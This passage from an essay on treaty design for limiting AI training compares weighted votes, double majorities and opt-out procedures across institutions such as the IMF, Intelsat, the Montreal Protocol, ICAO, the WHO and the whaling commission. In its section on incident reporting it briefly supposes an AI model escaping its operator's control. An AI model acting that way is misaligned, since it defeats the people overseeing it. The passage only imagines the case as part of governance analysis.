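The trade arrangement is useful without the United States because a promise between China and the European Union has value whatever Washington does. A tax convention could partly work without it because each country controls its own market. A treaty limiting AI training would do much less without a frontier state, since that state's companies could keep training larger models at home, and any resulting catastrophe would also affect the countries that had signed. Members could keep such models off their own markets, which would reduce some deployment risks but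 would not prevent the training.

The new treaty might also lose the other frontier state, because that state would have much less reason to accept a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP if its rival did not. That would leave twenty-eight states with no frontier companies, hardly any of which were doing the training that the treaty would limit.

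## Weighted votes and double majorities

To keep both frontier states as members, a treaty will have to offer each of them more influence than one vote in thirty. It can do this without an explicit veto by giving some states more votes than others or by requiring a second majority within a particular group. The same rules can protect weak states from strong ones, but small changes in the numbers can greatly shift the balance of power.

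### When thirty votes count as much as forty

Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, hold 40, 30, 15 and 15 votes. A proposal passes if it gets the number of votes the treaty requires, called the quota. A state has a veto if the other three cannot reach the quota without it. At a quota of 67, A has a veto because the others hold only 60 votes, but B does not because the others hold 70. Raising the quota to 71 gives B a veto too, because 70 votes are no longer enough.

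The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of power. To calculate it, list every combination of states that can pass a proposal and note whose votes are decisive, meaning that the proposal would fail without them. At a quota of 67, there are five such combinations:

| States in favour | Votes | States whose votes are decisive |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B |
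| A, C, D | 70 | A, C, D |
| A, B, C | 85 | A, B |
| A, B, D | 85 | A, B |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | A |

A is decisive five times, B three times, and C and D once each, for a total of ten. Each state's index is its share of that total, so A has 50%, B 30%, and C and D 10% each.

At a quota of 71, the first two combinations fail. In each of the two combinations with 85 votes, all three supporters are now decisive. When all four states vote in favour, only A and B are decisive. A and B are therefore decisive three times each, and C and D once each. The index becomes 37.5% each for A and B, even though B has ten fewer votes than A, and 12.5% each for C and D.

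These percentages are shares of all decisive votes, not the chance that a state's vote will be decisive. The other three states can vote in eight ways, and B's vote decides the result in three of them at either quota. A's vote decides it in five at the lower quota and three at the higher one. B's veto therefore only makes it harder for A to pass proposals without B, and doesn't help B to pass anything.

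The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely. If A and B are rivals that always vote on opposite sides, nothing can pass at a quota of 71. At 67, A's proposals can pass only if both C and D support them. The relationship between the United States and China could easily matter more than the number of votes each held.

### The IMF's 85% rule

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic distress, gives members votes mainly according to their financial subscriptions. According to Forethought, these subscriptions depend on a formula based on the size of a member's economy, its openness to trade, its currency reserves and how much its international receipts vary. Members also share about 5% of all votes equally, which helps the smallest a little.

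The United States has about 16.5% of the votes in the IMF, while Japan and China have about 6% each. Amendments and changes to the subscriptions need 85% of the votes, so the United States is the only country that can block them alone. The European Union's members could also block them by voting together. Loans need only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States has no formal veto over them, and the Executive Board usually decides by consensus.

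The United States began with more than 30% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), enough to veto amendments, which then required 80%. As its share fell towards 20%, it was about to lose that veto. The members preserved it by agreeing to raise the requirement to 85%, a change that took effect in 1978.

The veto also makes it hard to update the weights. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that moved about 6% of subscriptions towards emerging economies, including China, and left the American veto in place. The reform needed American consent to take effect, and Congress did not approve it until December 2015.

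China used a similar design when it led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. The bank's most important decisions need three quarters of the votes, and China has more than a quarter, so it can block them alone. According to Forethought, Britain joined with around 3% of the votes and the Netherlands with around 1%.

Each frontier state has favoured weighted voting in a bank where the weights gave it a veto. China has also stayed in the IMF without a veto, so a great power may accept a small share of the votes if membership is valuable enough. But these are lending institutions, where members broadly accept that larger contributors should have more control. A country can also refuse an IMF loan if it dislikes the conditions, whereas a state outvoted on an AI limit would have to obey it.

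### Why the United States gave up control of Intelsat

Intelsat, founded in 1964, set up and ran the first global communications satellite system. The United States could have built one alone, but Forethought says the country wanted the public relations benefits of an international organisation and was willing to give up some control to get them.

The United States gave up little control of Intelsat at first. Under the interim agreements, each member's votes depended on its telephone traffic, counting international and long-distance domestic calls. The United States began with 61% of the votes, Western Europe with 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia with 8.5% together. If members could not agree unanimously on one of fourteen key subjects, a proposal needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia did not have enough votes to make up that 12.5%, so the United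 States needed at least some European support.

After 60 days, decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the choice of satellites needed only the American votes plus 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not stop them. New members could take no more than 17% of the votes in total, which kept the American share above half.

The definitive agreements, in force from 1973, based votes on use of the Intelsat system and capped the American share at 40% however much the country used. Important decisions on the board needed either two thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three governors. The United States could block the first route alone, since the others had only 60%. To block the second, it needed three other governors on its side, so it could no longer veto important decisions alone.

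The United States probably accepted this for several reasons. The existing agreements were meant to be temporary, and other members resented the control they gave to Comsat, the American company that managed the system. The United States also wanted a single global network, and European countries were starting to develop their own satellites. Finally, the cap was becoming less restrictive as other countries' traffic grew, and the American share of use later fell well below 40%.

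Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because the United States, which had a large technological lead, first shared control and then accepted a smaller share. But the network became more useful to American callers with every country that joined. A frontier state gains no similar benefit when countries that were never going to train large models join a limit on training. Forethought has proposed an AI project modelled on Intelsat, with 52% of the votes for the United States, but that project would build AI as well as restrict it, so it would have something to share with its members.

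### Chambers at the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its 36-member Council has four seats each for major consumers of the minerals found there, major investors in seabed mining, and major exporters of the same minerals from land. The other 24 seats go to developing states with special interests and to states chosen to balance the regions.

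Each of the three groups of four forms a voting chamber, and the developing states among the other 24 members form a fourth. A decision on substance needs two thirds of the members voting, and it fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Three of the four investors could therefore defeat a proposal that the other 33 members supported, but a two-two split in their chamber would not block it. Decisions on distributing the benefits of mining require consensus.

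These rules come from a 1994 agreement that revised the seabed part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, largely to meet American objections. The agreement guarantees the United States a place in the consumers' chamber if it joins, but it never has. According to Forethought, this is because the United States refused to join without weighted voting.

The Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement and sent it to the Senate, where a treaty needs two thirds of the votes, but the full Senate has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 of the 100 senators declared their opposition, exactly enough to block it. They objected to paying royalties to an international body and to giving it authority over American companies, and different voting weights would not have addressed either objection.

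The other members went ahead without the United States, but by the end of 2025 they had not finished the rules for commercial mining. In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered his government to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. A voting rule that satisfies a frontier state's negotiators may therefore not satisfy its legislature, and the state can keep pursuing the activity without joining.

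### Adjusting the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the ozone treaty behind the methyl bromide case, is the closest precedent for an adjustable AI threshold. It has 198 parties, including both frontier states, and a majority can tighten its existing limits for all of them.

Article 2 of the current text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out the procedure for adjustments. The parties must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting. They first make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by two thirds of those present and voting, provided the two thirds include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. The decision binds every party, and none can opt out while remaining in the treaty. It normally takes effect six months after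 the parties receive formal notice.

The Montreal Protocol's original voting rule weighted countries by their consumption of the controlled chemicals. According to *Article 2*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, a two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. That gave the heaviest users the most influence over limits on their own use. The rule would also have worked badly over time, because countries that stopped using the chemicals would have lost their weight, leaving more power to those that had not.

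In 1990, when far fewer developing countries had joined, the parties agreed to replace this rule with the double majority. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, though probably more because of a new fund to help developing countries pay for the transition than because of the voting change.

Today the double majority mainly protects developed countries. Under the treaty, about 148 parties count as developing and about 50 as developed. If all of them vote, a proposal needs 132 votes to reach two thirds. Even with every developed country in favour, 82 of those votes must come from developing countries, which is more than half of them, so requiring a separate majority of developing countries makes no difference. But about 25 developed countries can block a proposal, whereas under an ordinary two-thirds rule it would take 67 opponents.

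The United States has no veto under this rule, though the European Union comes closer to having one. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Rules applicable to the election of the officers*, the Union can cast as many votes as it has member states in the treaty. That gives it 27 votes, more than half of the developed group's total. The European Union and most developing countries could together impose a stricter limit on the United States.

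### A vote that nobody has needed

The parties adjusted the controls at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The 1987 text would have cut developed countries' use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, to half its 1986 level from the middle of 1998. Adjustments cut it to zero by 1996, except for essential uses. Governments did not have to ratify these changes. The procedure is quick enough that changes the parties agreed in November 2018 were due to take effect on 21 June 2019, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*.

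Since 1990 the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to tighten its own schedule if the protocol's becomes stricter, which makes it easier for the United States to comply. No such requirement covered the side decisions in the methyl bromide case.

The parties appear never to have used their power to adjust controls by vote. In an article on the climate talks, Grist writes that the protocol "didn't vote on anything until 2016", but doesn't say what that vote was on. The main decision of 2016 was the Kigali Amendment, which added a group of refrigerant gases called HFCs to the treaty. IISD's *Parties Amend Montreal Protocol to Address HFCs* describes it as a consensus decision, reached after nearly 24 hours of talks, so the vote was apparently on something else.

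A power to vote can change what an objector expects to gain by holding out, even if the power is never used. In the climate talks, an objector that refuses every compromise keeps the status quo. Under the Montreal Protocol, the other states could respond by voting through the text they prefer, so an objector with few allies does better by asking for an exception or more time. Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Grist that consensus works only because of the threat of a vote. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher, has suggested a similar double majority for the climate talks, though she doubts that the lack of voting is the main reason for their slow progress.

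This threat is hard to separate from the protocol's other advantages. Chemical companies could make money from substitutes, and the treaty restricts trade with countries outside it. Developing countries also receive money, and in November 2026 the parties agreed to provide $695 million for 2027–2029, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). A state can replace a refrigerant it phases out, but if it gives up its largest training runs, it may have no substitute for the models it would have built.

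The threat of a vote can also be weak. In November 2025 Czechia nominated itself for a seat on the committee that examines breaches of the protocol, and Russia objected. Two dozen states supported Czechia, and the rules allow a secret ballot, but the parties argued past midnight and postponed the choice to an extra meeting in 2026, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) recounts. Parties that avoid voting on a committee seat may be even more reluctant to outvote the United States or China on something important. At the same meeting, however, the parties did suspend North Korea's trade in a class of refrigerants because the country had repeatedly exceeded its limits.

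The procedure covers only changes to existing controls. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Nine years after the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, 29 of the 198 had not ratified it. Parties to an AI treaty with the same rules could vote to lower its training threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP, but a limit on something the treaty did not cover, such as the computing power used to run finished models, would bind only the states that ratified it.

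Even with these caveats, few other precedents come as close as the protocol to what an AI body would need. Both frontier states joined it, although it lets other parties tighten a binding limit on their industries and gives neither state a veto. Its record doesn't show how either state would react to losing a vote, because neither seems to have lost one on an adjustment.

### Choosing weights for an AI body

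An AI body could base votes on compute, population or money, or give every member the same number.

| Basis for votes | Who gains most | How a state could manipulate it | How often it needs revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The United States, then China and other hosts of large data centres | Overstate its chips, stockpile them or claim those it rents | At least once a year |
| Population | India and China | Inflate its census | Every five to ten years |
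| Money | Rich states willing to pay | Pay more before an important vote, or threaten to stop paying | Every budget period |
| Equal votes | Small states | Recruit friendly states as members, or trade aid for votes | Never, though each new member dilutes the rest |

Votes based on compute would match each state's influence to its share of the burden, which a frontier state would probably ask for. But they would repeat the defect of the original ozone rule by rewarding states for acquiring more of what the treaty is meant to control. Negotiators would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf earns votes for the United States or the host country. They could give states some reason not to hide chips by counting only those that inspectors had verified, so that a state that hid chips would lose votes.

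Population is much harder to fake and changes slowly. India and China together have slightly more than a third of the world's people, so in a global body they could jointly block a two-thirds majority. The United States, whose share is far smaller, would gain little compared with a system of one state, one vote.

Weighting votes by financial contribution suits an organisation that builds something. ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, does this, which gives the European Union about 46% of the vote and the six other members, including the United States and China, about 9% each. Both frontier states have accepted small weights in a technology project, though Forethought notes that the budget, new members and amendments require unanimity. A body that mainly restricts AI would need less money, and it would be odd for a state to gain more say over everyone's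 safety by paying for more inspectors.

Equal votes need no formula, but they do not protect a frontier state unless the treaty adds a second majority. That protection then depends on who belongs to the second group, as in the thirty-state dispute. If the group contains the four states with the most compute and the treaty copies the seabed rule, the United States and China together cannot block a decision without a third state. States would also argue over membership. At the 2025 ozone meeting, Kyrgyzstan complained that some members of its regional group were trying to exclude it and four other Central Asian countries, which would have prevented the five from nominating candidates for the treaty's committees.

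Weighting votes by compute also favours the leader over its rival. If one frontier state had 60% of the thirty members' compute, its rival 20%, and the remaining twenty-eight states 20% between them, the leader could pass anything alone by simple majority. With a two-thirds quota, the leader would have a veto but its rival would not. The rival would have a veto only if the quota were above 80%, and the twenty-eight could then also block a decision by all voting together.

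Negotiators could instead fix the weights. If the two frontier states had 35 votes each out of 100 and the other twenty-eight members shared the remaining 30, a two-thirds rule would give each of them a veto. But together the two would have 70 votes, enough to impose a limit on everyone else, perhaps one that protected their own lead. Requiring a majority of member states as well would prevent this, because the frontier states would need the support of at least fourteen others. This combination gives both strong and weak states a reason to join, though either frontier state could still block any decision.

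Fixed weights would become outdated if a third country caught up, and the states with vetoes could refuse to change them, as the US Congress did for five years at the IMF. The treaty could set a formula for recalculating votes automatically, without any state having to approve each change. A frontier state whose share was falling would then lose its veto on a known date, and might insist on a higher quota before it signed.

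## The right to opt out of a majority decision

An opt-out exempts only the state that uses it, whereas a veto blocks the decision for every member. In the thirty-state dispute, an opt-out would let the threshold fall to 10²⁴ FLOP for twenty-nine states while the objector's companies stayed under the old threshold.

Opt-outs take three main forms. Under an objection procedure, a decision binds every member that does not object in writing before a deadline. A reservation lets a state accept a decision but exclude or change part of it for itself. A state can also notify a difference, which means telling the other members that its practice differs from an international standard. In each case, the rule applies to a state that does nothing.

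### Aviation standards

A pilot flying from Paris to Jakarta needs runway markings and radio procedures to mean the same thing at both airports. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets standards for this purpose. Its powers come from the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, which governments signed in Chicago in December 1944 (eighth edition, ICAO, 2000).

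Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, two thirds of ICAO's elected Council can adopt a standard. It takes effect after at least three months unless a majority of all member states (97 governments) disapprove.

Under Article 38, a single government can still opt out of a standard without permission if it finds compliance impracticable or thinks it needs a different rule. It must give ICAO "immediate notification" of the difference, or notify it within sixty days if the change is to an existing standard. *Implementation of Annex 9* (Thaker 2018), a presentation by an ICAO official, describes the standards as having "conditional binding force". ICAO sends governments separate forms for disapproving of a standard and for reporting differences, so a state can accept a standard for other states while departing from it at home.

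Many differences are minor. One ICAO amendment introduced a special approval for electronic flight bags, the devices that replace a pilot's paper charts, in private and other non-airline flying. European Union rules differed from the amendment, so the member states would have to notify ICAO of the difference, according to a proposal on EU Monitor.

A state that departs too far from ICAO's standards risks having its airlines turned away abroad, because Article 33 requires other countries to recognise its pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. States may depart from ICAO's rules of the air over their own territory, but Article 12 gives them no right to do so over the high seas, where no state controls the airspace.

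The system depends on governments knowing and admitting where they differ, and many do not. GlobalSpec, which sells technical standards, reports in its summary of an ICAO manual that draws on the organisation's audits that more than 70% of states had no effective system for identifying and notifying differences. A government that reports no differences may be complying fully or may never have checked.

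### The health regulations

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require countries to watch for outbreaks, report serious ones and prepare for emergencies. The World Health Assembly, where each member state has one vote, can adopt or amend the regulations by majority. Changes then bind every state that does not reject them or enter a reservation within a set period.

The Assembly adopted a large set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, according to a European Union decision on them. The amendments created a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and expanded the WHO's role in promoting fair access to medicines and vaccines. States had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments.

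The United States opted out of the amendments on 18 July. In a joint statement published that day by the US health department, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the amendments risked "unwarranted interference with our national sovereign right to make health policy". They also complained of vague wording, digital health documents and Chinese influence over the WHO. The amendments would have bound the United States even though it was leaving the WHO.

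As part of the government's case for rejection, HHS claimed that the WHO would be able to order lockdowns. Experts told FactCheck.org that this was "entirely untrue" (*RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations*, 2025). The mistake made no legal difference, because the regulations do not require a state to give reasons for a rejection.

The United States started this round of amendments in January 2022 and joined the consensus in 2024, then elected a new president before the objection deadline. A long objection period gives parliaments time to consider a decision, but it also leaves time for a government to change its mind or be voted out.

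Ten other states rejected the amendments. Argentina, Israel and Italy seem to have had political reasons similar to the American ones. The other seven, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, said they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. They used the opt-out mainly to gain time, and it addressed the German constitutional court's concern that a government might accept new obligations before parliament had approved them.

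New Zealand followed in 2026 by rejecting the new WHO pandemic rules. It had more time to decide than most states because it had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the deadlines. McLennan (2026), in *NZ's rejection of new WHO pandemic rules makes 'no real sense'*, reports that the health and foreign ministers decided without asking the cabinet and then gave different reasons. The health minister said that New Zealand had not completed its domestic procedures.

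States that reject an amendment are still bound by the older regulations, so different states follow different rules. If the WHO's director-general declares a pandemic emergency, several large countries will not have accepted that level of alert. The system can probably work despite this, since those countries must still report outbreaks under the older text.

Opting out of part of an amendment is harder than rejecting all of it. A government that wants a partial exemption must enter a reservation that doesn't conflict with the purpose of the regulations, and other states have three months to object. If at least a third of them object and the government maintains its reservation, the Assembly can refuse it by majority vote. Nobody can refuse an outright rejection, so a government in a hurry has some reason to reject the whole text.

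### The vote to stop commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission is a much harder test, because its majority tried to close down the whaling industry in countries that wanted to keep it. Each member has one vote, and changes to the commission's binding rules on hunting need three quarters of the votes cast, excluding abstentions.

A change to the International Whaling Commission's rules takes effect after ninety days unless a member government objects. If one does, the change is delayed another ninety days for everyone, and other governments can object in the meantime. It then binds all members except the objectors. In 1951 Australia objected to a paragraph on sperm whales. The rest of that year's changes came into force on 18 November, but that paragraph was delayed until 20 February 1952, according to a notice to member governments, *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned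 Convention*. The extra time lets governments protect their whalers from a limit that competitors have escaped, but it also means that one objection can lead to others.

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The proposal needed 24 votes. Many of the states in favour had no whaling industry, and some had joined only recently, encouraged by opponents of whaling. The outvoted states could fairly object that many of the states voting for the limits would not share the burden.

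| Outvoted state | Did it object? | What it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes, and it still does | Resumed commercial whaling in 1993 |
| Japan | Yes, but it later withdrew the objection | Hunted under research permits from 1987 and left the commission in 2019 |
| Soviet Union | Yes, and Russia still does | Stopped commercial whaling in 1987 |
| Peru | Yes, but it withdrew the objection in 1983 | Stopped whaling |
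| Iceland | No | Left in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation and resumed commercial whaling in 2006 |
| South Korea | No | Stopped commercial whaling in 1986 |
| Brazil | No | Stopped whaling and banned it in 1987 |

Three of the seven states that voted against the moratorium on commercial whaling did not opt out, although they had the legal right to. Opting out risked American sanctions, because American law allowed the government to restrict fish imports from countries that undermined the moratorium and required it to cut their fishing rights in American waters. Iceland, one of the three, later obtained an exemption by leaving the International Whaling Commission and rejoining with a reservation against the moratorium. The members accepted the reservation by a single vote.

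### Japan's objection and withdrawal

Japan objected in time and could have gone on whaling legally as a member indefinitely. But its fishing fleet's catch in American waters was worth far more than its whaling. When the United States threatened to cut off access to those waters, Japan agreed to withdraw the objection, with effect from 1987 and 1988. The United States shut the Japanese fleet out by 1988 anyway, to make room for American boats. The deadline for objecting had passed by then, so Japan could not renew its objection.

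Japan turned to another clause of the whaling convention, which lets each government issue permits to kill whales for research. Its ships killed several hundred whales a year, and more than a thousand in some years, and the meat went on sale. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled, by 12 votes to 4, that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify for the research exception. Japan stopped the hunt for a season and then began a new, smaller programme.

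In September 2018 Japan asked the International Whaling Commission to allow some commercial whaling again, and lost by 41 votes to 27. That December it announced it would leave the commission. It resumed commercial whaling in July 2019, but only in its own waters, and gave up whaling in the Antarctic. Its annual catch fell from about 640 whales in 2018 to around 300.

Norway, by contrast, kept its objection despite years of protest and threats of American sanctions, and it remains a member. Its whalers have at times caught more whales than Japan's, yet it has not needed to leave, and it reports its catches to the commission. The comparison suggests that the opt-out kept Norway in and that pressing Japan to give up the same right helped to drive it out thirty years later. Two countries are a small sample, and Japan also resented the 2014 judgment and had influential politicians from whaling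 towns. But it is hard to see why Japan would have left if its objection had still been in force.

### Did the objections weaken the moratorium?

Whalers killed more than 60,000 whales a year in the early 1960s and were still killing more than 10,000 a year at the time of the vote. Since 1990, commercial and research hunts together have killed fewer than about 2,000 a year, and recently Norway and Japan have killed fewer than 1,000 a year between them. Several whale populations have recovered strongly, including most humpback populations.

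The vote was not the only cause of the decline in whaling. The commission had been cutting quotas for a decade, many species had become too scarce to hunt profitably, and demand for whale products had collapsed. American threats also achieved much of what the moratorium could not legally compel. Still, the moratorium coincided with a very large fall in whaling, even though some of the main whaling nations were outside it.

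In earlier decades, the International Whaling Commission's objection procedure weakened protection for whales. Most members were whaling nations, and an objection by one could lead its competitors to object too. The commission often set weak limits to avoid this. By 1982 most members no longer hunted whales, so an objection by Japan or Norway did not tempt them to hunt.

Open objections are also better than secret breaches because other governments can see what the objecting state is doing. When Norway hunts under its objection, they at least know how many whales it takes. The Soviet Union voted for many of the International Whaling Commission's limits and then broke them, killing about 180,000 whales between 1948 and 1979 that it never reported, so the commission's scientific advisers were working from false figures.

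The three-quarters rule has since protected the moratorium from its opponents. In 2006, a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary passed by 33 to 32, but it did not lift the moratorium, which would have needed about 49 of those 65 votes. The commission has kept using the same procedure for routine changes, such as the revised dates in *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1996).

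An opt-out can directly undo the restraint of the states that comply. In 1995 members of the fisheries organisation for the northwest Atlantic agreed to catch 27,000 tonnes of Greenland halibut, of which the European Union would get about 3,400. The Union lodged a lawful objection and gave itself 18,630, which would have meant taking fish that the others were leaving in the sea. Canada, which had been promised the largest share, sent patrol boats and seized a Spanish trawler in international waters. The two sides then negotiated a bigger European share and stricter inspection.

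### Objections that need a reason

Governments had decades of experience with opt-out procedures when they negotiated a treaty on marine life beyond national waters, adopted in 2023. The treaty allows its parties to create protected areas on the high seas. It came into force on 17 January 2026. China has ratified it, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

Under Article 23 of the high seas biodiversity treaty (United Nations, 2023), the parties first seek consensus on measures such as marine protected areas. If they fail, they can vote on a measure once two thirds of those present and voting agree that all efforts to reach consensus have been exhausted. Adopting the measure then takes three quarters of those present and voting. It binds every party after 120 days, except those that object in writing within that time.

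So far this resembles the whaling rule, but an objector must also give at least one of three reasons:

- the decision is inconsistent with the agreement, or with the objector's rights and duties under the law of the sea;
- the decision "unjustifiably discriminates in form or in fact" against it;
- it "cannot practicably comply" for now, after making all reasonable efforts.

A state cannot object merely because it dislikes the decision or by making a general appeal to sovereignty. It must also adopt measures "equivalent in effect" as far as practicable, avoid undermining the decision, and report on what it is doing. Every three years it must renew the objection in writing and explain its grounds again. If it does not, the objection lapses and the decision binds the state 120 days later.

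These conditions would have mattered in the earlier cases. Norway could hardly have claimed that hunting several hundred whales was equivalent in effect to hunting none. The United States would have needed a more specific argument than national sovereignty to reject the health amendments, and a later administration could have ended the rejection by not renewing it.

A weakness of Article 23, however, is that the other parties cannot overturn an objection they find unconvincing, so a determined government can claim discrimination and still opt out. Some fisheries treaties send each objection to an independent panel, which can find either that the objection is unfounded or that the majority treated the objector unfairly. In 2013, one such panel agreed with Russia that a decision giving it no share of the South Pacific jack mackerel catch was discriminatory, and recommended a different measure.

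No state has yet had a chance to use the new procedure. The parties can vote on a protected area only after a proposal, public consultation and scientific review, and the agreement allowed a year for holding the first conference. It is not yet clear whether governments will give honest reasons for their objections or renew them out of habit. The agreement also exempts warships and military aircraft, so it doesn't test whether an opt-out would lead states to accept majority decisions about their armed forces.

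### Which AI rules could survive an opt-out

An AI rule can work despite opt-outs if each state's compliance reduces the danger by itself. This was true of whaling, where Brazil saved whales by ending its hunt even while Norway kept hunting. Opt-outs would defeat an AI rule if one unrestricted developer were enough to cause the harm.

Incident reporting can still work fairly well when a state opts out. Suppose the body requires governments to report serious AI failures, such as a model that escapes its operator's control, and a state with frontier AI laboratories opts out. The other members still learn from each other's reports, since the opt-out does not make those reports false. But they lose a great deal, because many of the most important incidents would happen in the laboratories of the state that opted out, and the remaining reports might make AI look safer than it is. The main risk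 is that companies elsewhere will ask why they should publish embarrassing failures when their competitors need not.

The aviation rule is a good precedent for testing standards. Suppose the body requires developers to test whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and a state notifies it that its own tests are less demanding. Other governments could then refuse to admit models from that state until someone had tested them properly, just as they can refuse to recognise a substandard airworthiness certificate. Companies that want foreign customers would have a reason to meet the international standard even if their own government required less. The rule would give no protection against a model that a company or army uses only at home. If AI regulators were as bad at reporting differences as aviation authorities have been, other countries would not know which models to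 keep out, so the body would need to check for differences itself.

Opt-outs from deployment limits vary more in how much they harm other states. If the body bans AI systems that diagnose patients without a doctor and one state opts out, the patients at risk are mostly its own. Opting out also lets a country with few doctors make a different choice. But if a state opts out of a limit on releasing models that can carry out cyberattacks, people using a model released there could attack computers in every member state. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, anyone in the world can copy them, and no later decision can undo that. A treaty could therefore allow opt-outs from limits on local uses and refuse them for limits on systems that can do serious harm across borders.

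A training ban is the clearest case of a rule that one unrestricted developer can defeat, so an opt-out by a frontier state would do about as much damage as its refusal to join. The whaling procedure would make this worse, because once one frontier state objected, its rival would have another ninety days to object and would be under heavy pressure to do so. An opt-out by a smaller member could also do damage if developers moved their data centres there.

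The ban would still bind one frontier state, so fewer companies would be racing. That might provide some extra time, though the state would probably not accept the disadvantage for long.

Negotiators might keep the opt-out but have the limit take effect only if neither frontier state objects. Neither would then have to stop alone, but each opt-out would become a veto. A better compromise would be to ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP with no right to opt out of that ban, but let members opt out of later votes to lower the limit. A state that opted out would still be bound by the original limit. The Montreal Protocol is stricter and allows no opt-out even from later adjustments to its limits.

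The conditions in the high-seas agreement would help too, though its timetable is too slow for AI. At the recent rate of growth, the compute used to train frontier systems would increase sixty-four-fold during a three-year objection. An AI treaty would need to require states to renew their objections every few months, and to define what counts as an equivalent measure. For example, a state might offer to let foreign inspectors test every model between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP during training, instead of banning such models. If the tests were reliable, they might give the other members nearly as much safety as the ban.

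## Why outvoted states stay, comply or leave

A state that loses a vote and has no opt-out can comply, break the rule or leave the organisation. Hungary stayed in the EU but ignored the 2015 decision to relocate asylum seekers, while Japan eventually left the International Whaling Commission. Few international bodies can force a government to obey, so majority voting lasts only if outvoted states usually find compliance worthwhile.

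### A voting rule with nobody to enforce it

The economists Maggi and Morelli modelled this choice in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003). In both that paper and their published article (2006), they assume that nobody can make a sovereign country comply.

In the model, an organisation faces an endless series of proposals for joint action, such as changing a common tariff. The action works only if every member takes part. Each member then gets the same benefit, but the burden of taking part varies, and for some it exceeds the benefit. Members choose the voting rule before they know which future proposals would leave them worse off, and all are equally likely to lose from any given proposal. If one member defies a decision, the others stop cooperating permanently.

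Unanimity needs no enforcement in this model, because the members act only when every one of them gains. Under majority voting, an outvoted member has to act at a loss, and it complies only if

net loss from complying now ≤ d/(1 − d) × average gain per period from cooperation.

Here d, the discount factor, is what a benefit of 1 in the next period is worth today. A benefit of 1 in every later period is worth d + d² + d³ and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d). Patient, stable governments have a higher discount factor. The factor is also higher in organisations that make decisions often, because the next benefit arrives sooner.

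Maggi and Morelli find that when d is above a critical value, the members do best with the majority rule they would have chosen if someone could enforce it, and that when d is below that value, they do best with unanimity. Rules in between are never best. For example, if the members would have chosen to require 20 votes out of 30, they would never do best by requiring 27. A higher requirement means that fewer states are outvoted, but an outvoted state has just as much reason to disobey. The members also pass fewer useful decisions, so a state that disobeys has less to lose.

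This result seems to conflict with the earlier calculation from Buchanan and Tullock's theory, which assumed that outvoted states obey and found that most of the gain came from the first few steps away from unanimity. But this result also depends on an assumption, that every objector loses the same amount. If the states with the most to lose can usually persuade others to vote with them, a higher majority requirement will spare them the worst defeats.

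The model also predicts that members with similar interests will find majority voting easier to sustain, because they gain more from cooperating and so have more to lose by defecting. An organisation that handles both sensitive and technical subjects may do best to require unanimity on sensitive subjects and a majority on technical ones, roughly as the EU does.

Maggi and Morelli write that organisations move from unanimity to majority voting as they grow, and that it is hard to think of one that has moved from majority voting to unanimity. The European Economic Community after the Luxembourg compromise is a possible counterexample, although its written voting rule never changed.

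### Ten now, or one a year

Suppose an outvoted state loses 10 now by complying with a decision and gains 1 from cooperation in every later year. If its discount factor d is 0.9, future cooperation is worth 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the state defects. If d is 0.95, future cooperation is worth 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the state complies. The two choices are equally good when d is 10/11, or about 0.91.

Complying with a more sensitive decision might mean a loss of 30. Even the patient state would defy it, so a body with such members could use majority voting for decisions that impose small losses but would need unanimity for those that impose large ones.

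Payments can help in borderline cases. At d = 0.9 the state is only 1 short, so the majority could win its compliance by paying it slightly more than 1. Maggi and Morelli point out that the payment must come after the state complies, since otherwise it could take the money and defect. The state must then trust the majority to pay, and states can still bluff to get a payment. If d is low enough, no system of payments works and unanimity remains the best rule.

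### If AI will soon decide the balance of power

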